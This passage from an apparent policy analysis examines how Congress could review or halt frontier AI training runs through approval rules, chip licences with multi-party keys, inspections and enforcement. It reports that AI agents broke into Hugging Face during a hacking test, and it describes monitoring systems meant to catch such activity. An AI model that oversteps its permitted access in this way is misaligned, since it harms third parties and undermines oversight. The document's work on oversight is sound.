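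An approval rule would prevent the president from starting the run alone, but it might also delay harmless runs for a long time. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported that a House committee had approved 11 AI bills in July and that none had reached the floor by mid-September. The sponsors had split up a larger draft that would otherwise have gone to as many as eight committees. A fast track would be quicker for a single resolution, but 68 resolutions a year would take up a lot of floor time. Congress might then approve runs in batches, and members would have to accept a run they distrusted to permit the others.

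A committee with a key could stop the run by refusing to sign, and the president would have nothing to veto. This is the strongest of the four designs, but it is the one that depends on technology that hardly exists.

### How a key to the chips would work

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes AI chip licences that work as temporary passwords. Each licence unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its owner gets a new licence.

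In one design, the chip counts down its remaining allowance and generates a random number for each request. The licensing body signs the request with a private key, a number that only it has. The chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has permanently built in, then adds to its allowance. Because every request contains a new random number, the company can't reuse an old licence.

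Each chip in the hypothetical run would perform 5 × 10^21 operations. If a licence covered 10^21 operations, the company would need five licences, which gives the signing dates in the table. The licensing body could therefore look at test results from saved copies of the model and stop the run partway. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls such licensing a pause button, because it would let governments halt work on chips already in data centres.

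A multi-party system would require several signatures on each licence, for instance from the company, a federal agency and a committee. Nuclear forces use a similar rule so that no single person can launch a weapon. The committee could divide its own key among five members and let any three sign, so that one absent or corrupt member could not block a run.

The committee would also need some control over updates to the chips. Otherwise a president who couldn't get its signature might press the manufacturer to issue new software that no longer required it. The design in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) would accept a change to its rules only if enough of the parties named in advance authorised it.

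Engineers have not built such a system. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of controlling AI chips by how close they were to working. Hardware off-switches still needed research, and one estimate Ansari cites is 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to spread widely. Ansari called multi-party approval of training runs "speculative". It has no prototype, and nobody has settled how to manage the keys or what should happen when a keyholder fails to respond, though each day of delay would cost the company $6.8 million.

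A simpler version might come sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) argued that existing chips with certain common security features could support licensing within a year through changes to their firmware, the basic software that controls them. The H100 appeared to have those features. An attacker with expensive equipment might break the lock on one chip but would struggle to do so reliably on thousands.

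Congress has shown little interest in requiring such locks. The Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that exported chips stay where they are supposed to be, expressly does not require a kill switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, claims that the bill forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes from the 2025 text states only that they are not required. Congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to put the bill in the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

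House members have proposed a different "kill switch" bill that would leave the switch with the developers of the most powerful systems, requiring them to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut those systems down.

### Why a US committee probably could not hold a key

A court would probably treat the key as a legal power, though supporters might argue that it is only a piece of equipment. If the law required chips to run only with the committee's signature, the committee could stop a company from using its own property by withholding that signature, and *Chadha* forbids a committee to change people's legal rights in this way. Splitting the key among several members would not help, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar board of legislators in the airports case.

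The Constitution also bars members of Congress from holding federal office while they serve, and signing licences under a statute looks very much like the work of a federal official.

Congress could lawfully give the key to an agency and forbid the agency to sign until both chambers and the president had approved the run. The lock would make that approval rule harder to break but would give the committee no new power. A company could also voluntarily give a committee a key, but the company could presumably replace the firmware if it changed its mind.

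### If the company hides the run

The company could hardly hide the cluster, but it could claim to be using it to serve customers or to train a smaller model that needed no permission.

Under secret notice or a waiting period, legislators would not know there was anything to review. Under an approval rule, the company would break the law as soon as the run began, but someone would still have to discover the violation. In all these cases, the best source might be an employee who reported the run. Congress could make detection more likely by protecting such employees and paying for inspections.

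Inspectors could do a fair amount with existing tools. Electricity use reveals a large cluster, although it can't alone distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. Cloud companies already keep detailed records of what their customers use. Ansari cites software that identified AI training from such data with 95% accuracy, but nobody has tested it properly against a company trying to disguise its work. There is no serious technical obstacle to visiting data centres, and monthly visits would give inspectors four or five chances to discover the run before it finished.

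Chip licences would make concealment harder, because the company would have to request one before using the chips. It could still lie about the purpose, since a chip that only counts operations does not record whether they train a new model or answer customers' questions. It could also use older chips that have no lock.

### A run that restarted during the recess

OpenAI's decisions in August 2026 provide a real-world test of speed. In July, during a hacking test, some of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a program rewards it for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement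 learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August after meeting new safety and security requirements, and announced the restart on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Congress was in recess until 14 September, 17 days after the restart.

OpenAI could have telephoned the eight leaders before it resumed, but they could not have made it wait.

If a 30-day wait had instead begun with the announcement on 18 August, it would have ended on 17 September, three days after Congress returned. The House had only four legislative days left before its members went home to campaign, and the president could have taken ten days to consider a resolution. Congress could not realistically have blocked the run without returning early. Extending the wait to 60 days, as the AI OVERWATCH Act would do for chip exports in the summer, would have moved the deadline to 17 October, when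 House members were campaigning.

Counting only days when Congress was in session would have kept the deadline from passing during a recess, but the run might then have waited until well after the November election. A rule requiring approval could have caused the same delay. Some members wanted Congress to work faster. In September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to cancel the coming recess and vote on AI safeguards, as Saxena reported.

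A committee whose staff already knew the model could have met during the recess, in person or by secure video, and decided within the ten days between OpenAI's announcement and the restart. Congress could also borrow from Germany's emergency procedure for troop deployments by letting an urgent run start but requiring the company to stop if Congress refused consent after returning. This exception would be easier to defend for a run whose early stages posed little danger.

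### What a check at the start misses

The run OpenAI held back was further training for future versions of Astra, so a law that covered only the first stage of training might not have applied to it. OpenAI was already training Astra in July, but it did not conclude until 7 August that the model might have reached the company's "critical" level for hacking ability, and it confirmed this on 1 September. A committee that had approved the run at the start could not have seen those results.

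Ansari relays four other gaps in compute thresholds that researchers have identified. A company can give an existing model extra training that stays below the threshold, or use a large model to teach a smaller one. It can enlarge a model after training it below the threshold. It can also let a finished model do more computation on each question, which may improve its answers without further training.

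A company could also avoid review by splitting training into several smaller runs. On the hypothetical cluster, a run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations would take just under 29 days and need no permission. The law could count all the computation that went into a model, including that used for any earlier model it was built from or learned from. Inspectors would then have to trace the model's whole history, which would be difficult if the company had experimented with hundreds of versions.

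Congress could instead base the rule on the size of the cluster. President Biden's revoked order also required reports on clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, and the hypothetical cluster's theoretical maximum is exactly that. The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 on Chinese companies' access to chips abroad applies to far smaller clusters, equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Such a cluster would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A rule based on cluster size would cover a company that divided its work into smaller runs, but it would also apply to data centres that never trained a model.

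Some of the worst dangers may come after training. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, and OpenAI responded by pausing use of its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet. When training ends, the same 100,000 chips can run many copies of the new model, and a committee would have no new training run to review.

Legislators could not supervise this kind of use directly. OpenAI said its monitoring system was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were supposed to pause the activity if they could not rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. Congress could require every frontier developer to run such a system and have a committee's experts check that it worked. This would take considerable extra computing, since OpenAI estimated that monitoring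 added about 20% to the computing it covered.

Chip licences would also apply to this use, because the chips count every operation. But the keyholders could then, by failing to sign, shut down services that millions of people relied on.

### Who would enforce a refusal

A company might start the run on the planned day even if Congress had refused permission. Congress has no inspectors or marshals to send to a data centre. It can punish people who defy its investigations, but that power is much narrower. In 1934 the Senate had a lawyer arrested because his clients had removed papers it had subpoenaed, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrest the next year. Neither chamber has detained anyone for contempt since the 1930s.

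Today Congress usually asks the Justice Department to prosecute contempt, and the department can decline. The department prosecuted two of the four former Trump aides whom the House held in contempt in 2021 and 2022.

The main AI bills of 2026 leave enforcement to the executive. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a draft that would have a Commerce Department office oversee frontier developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted to give the federal government that power.

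The Sanders–Casar bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to issue permits for advanced AI work. Its secretary would have complete access to companies' computers and buildings, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

A fine would have to be large to deter a company from training without a license. The Commerce Department draft would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for companies that fail to follow their safety plans. If Congress set the same maximum for unlicensed training, a company with a single violation would pay up to $1 million a day to continue its run, while leaving its chips idle would cost nearly $7 million a day.

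The harder problem is a president who wants the run to continue, because he controls the officials who would have to stop it. In January 2025 a law took effect that barred app stores from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Congress had passed the law by large majorities, and the Supreme Court had upheld it unanimously. Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, then extended the order several times while he arranged a sale. Apple and Google restored the app after the attorney general assured them they would not be punished. A president could give an AI company the same assurance immediately after Congress refused its run.

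Prison terms might still deter the company's executives, since a later administration could prosecute them. But the president could pardon them before leaving office.

Congress could reduce its dependence on the president by letting state attorneys general sue under the federal law, as it already does for children's privacy online. OpenAI trained Astra in Texas, where a Democrat won the attorney general's office in November, according to Lau and colleagues. Texas could ask a federal judge to halt the run without the Justice Department's help. If the company defied the judge, the court would rely on the US Marshals, who are part of that department, to enforce the order. But few large companies would openly defy a judge, because their banks, insurers and chip suppliers might stop working with a company in contempt of court.
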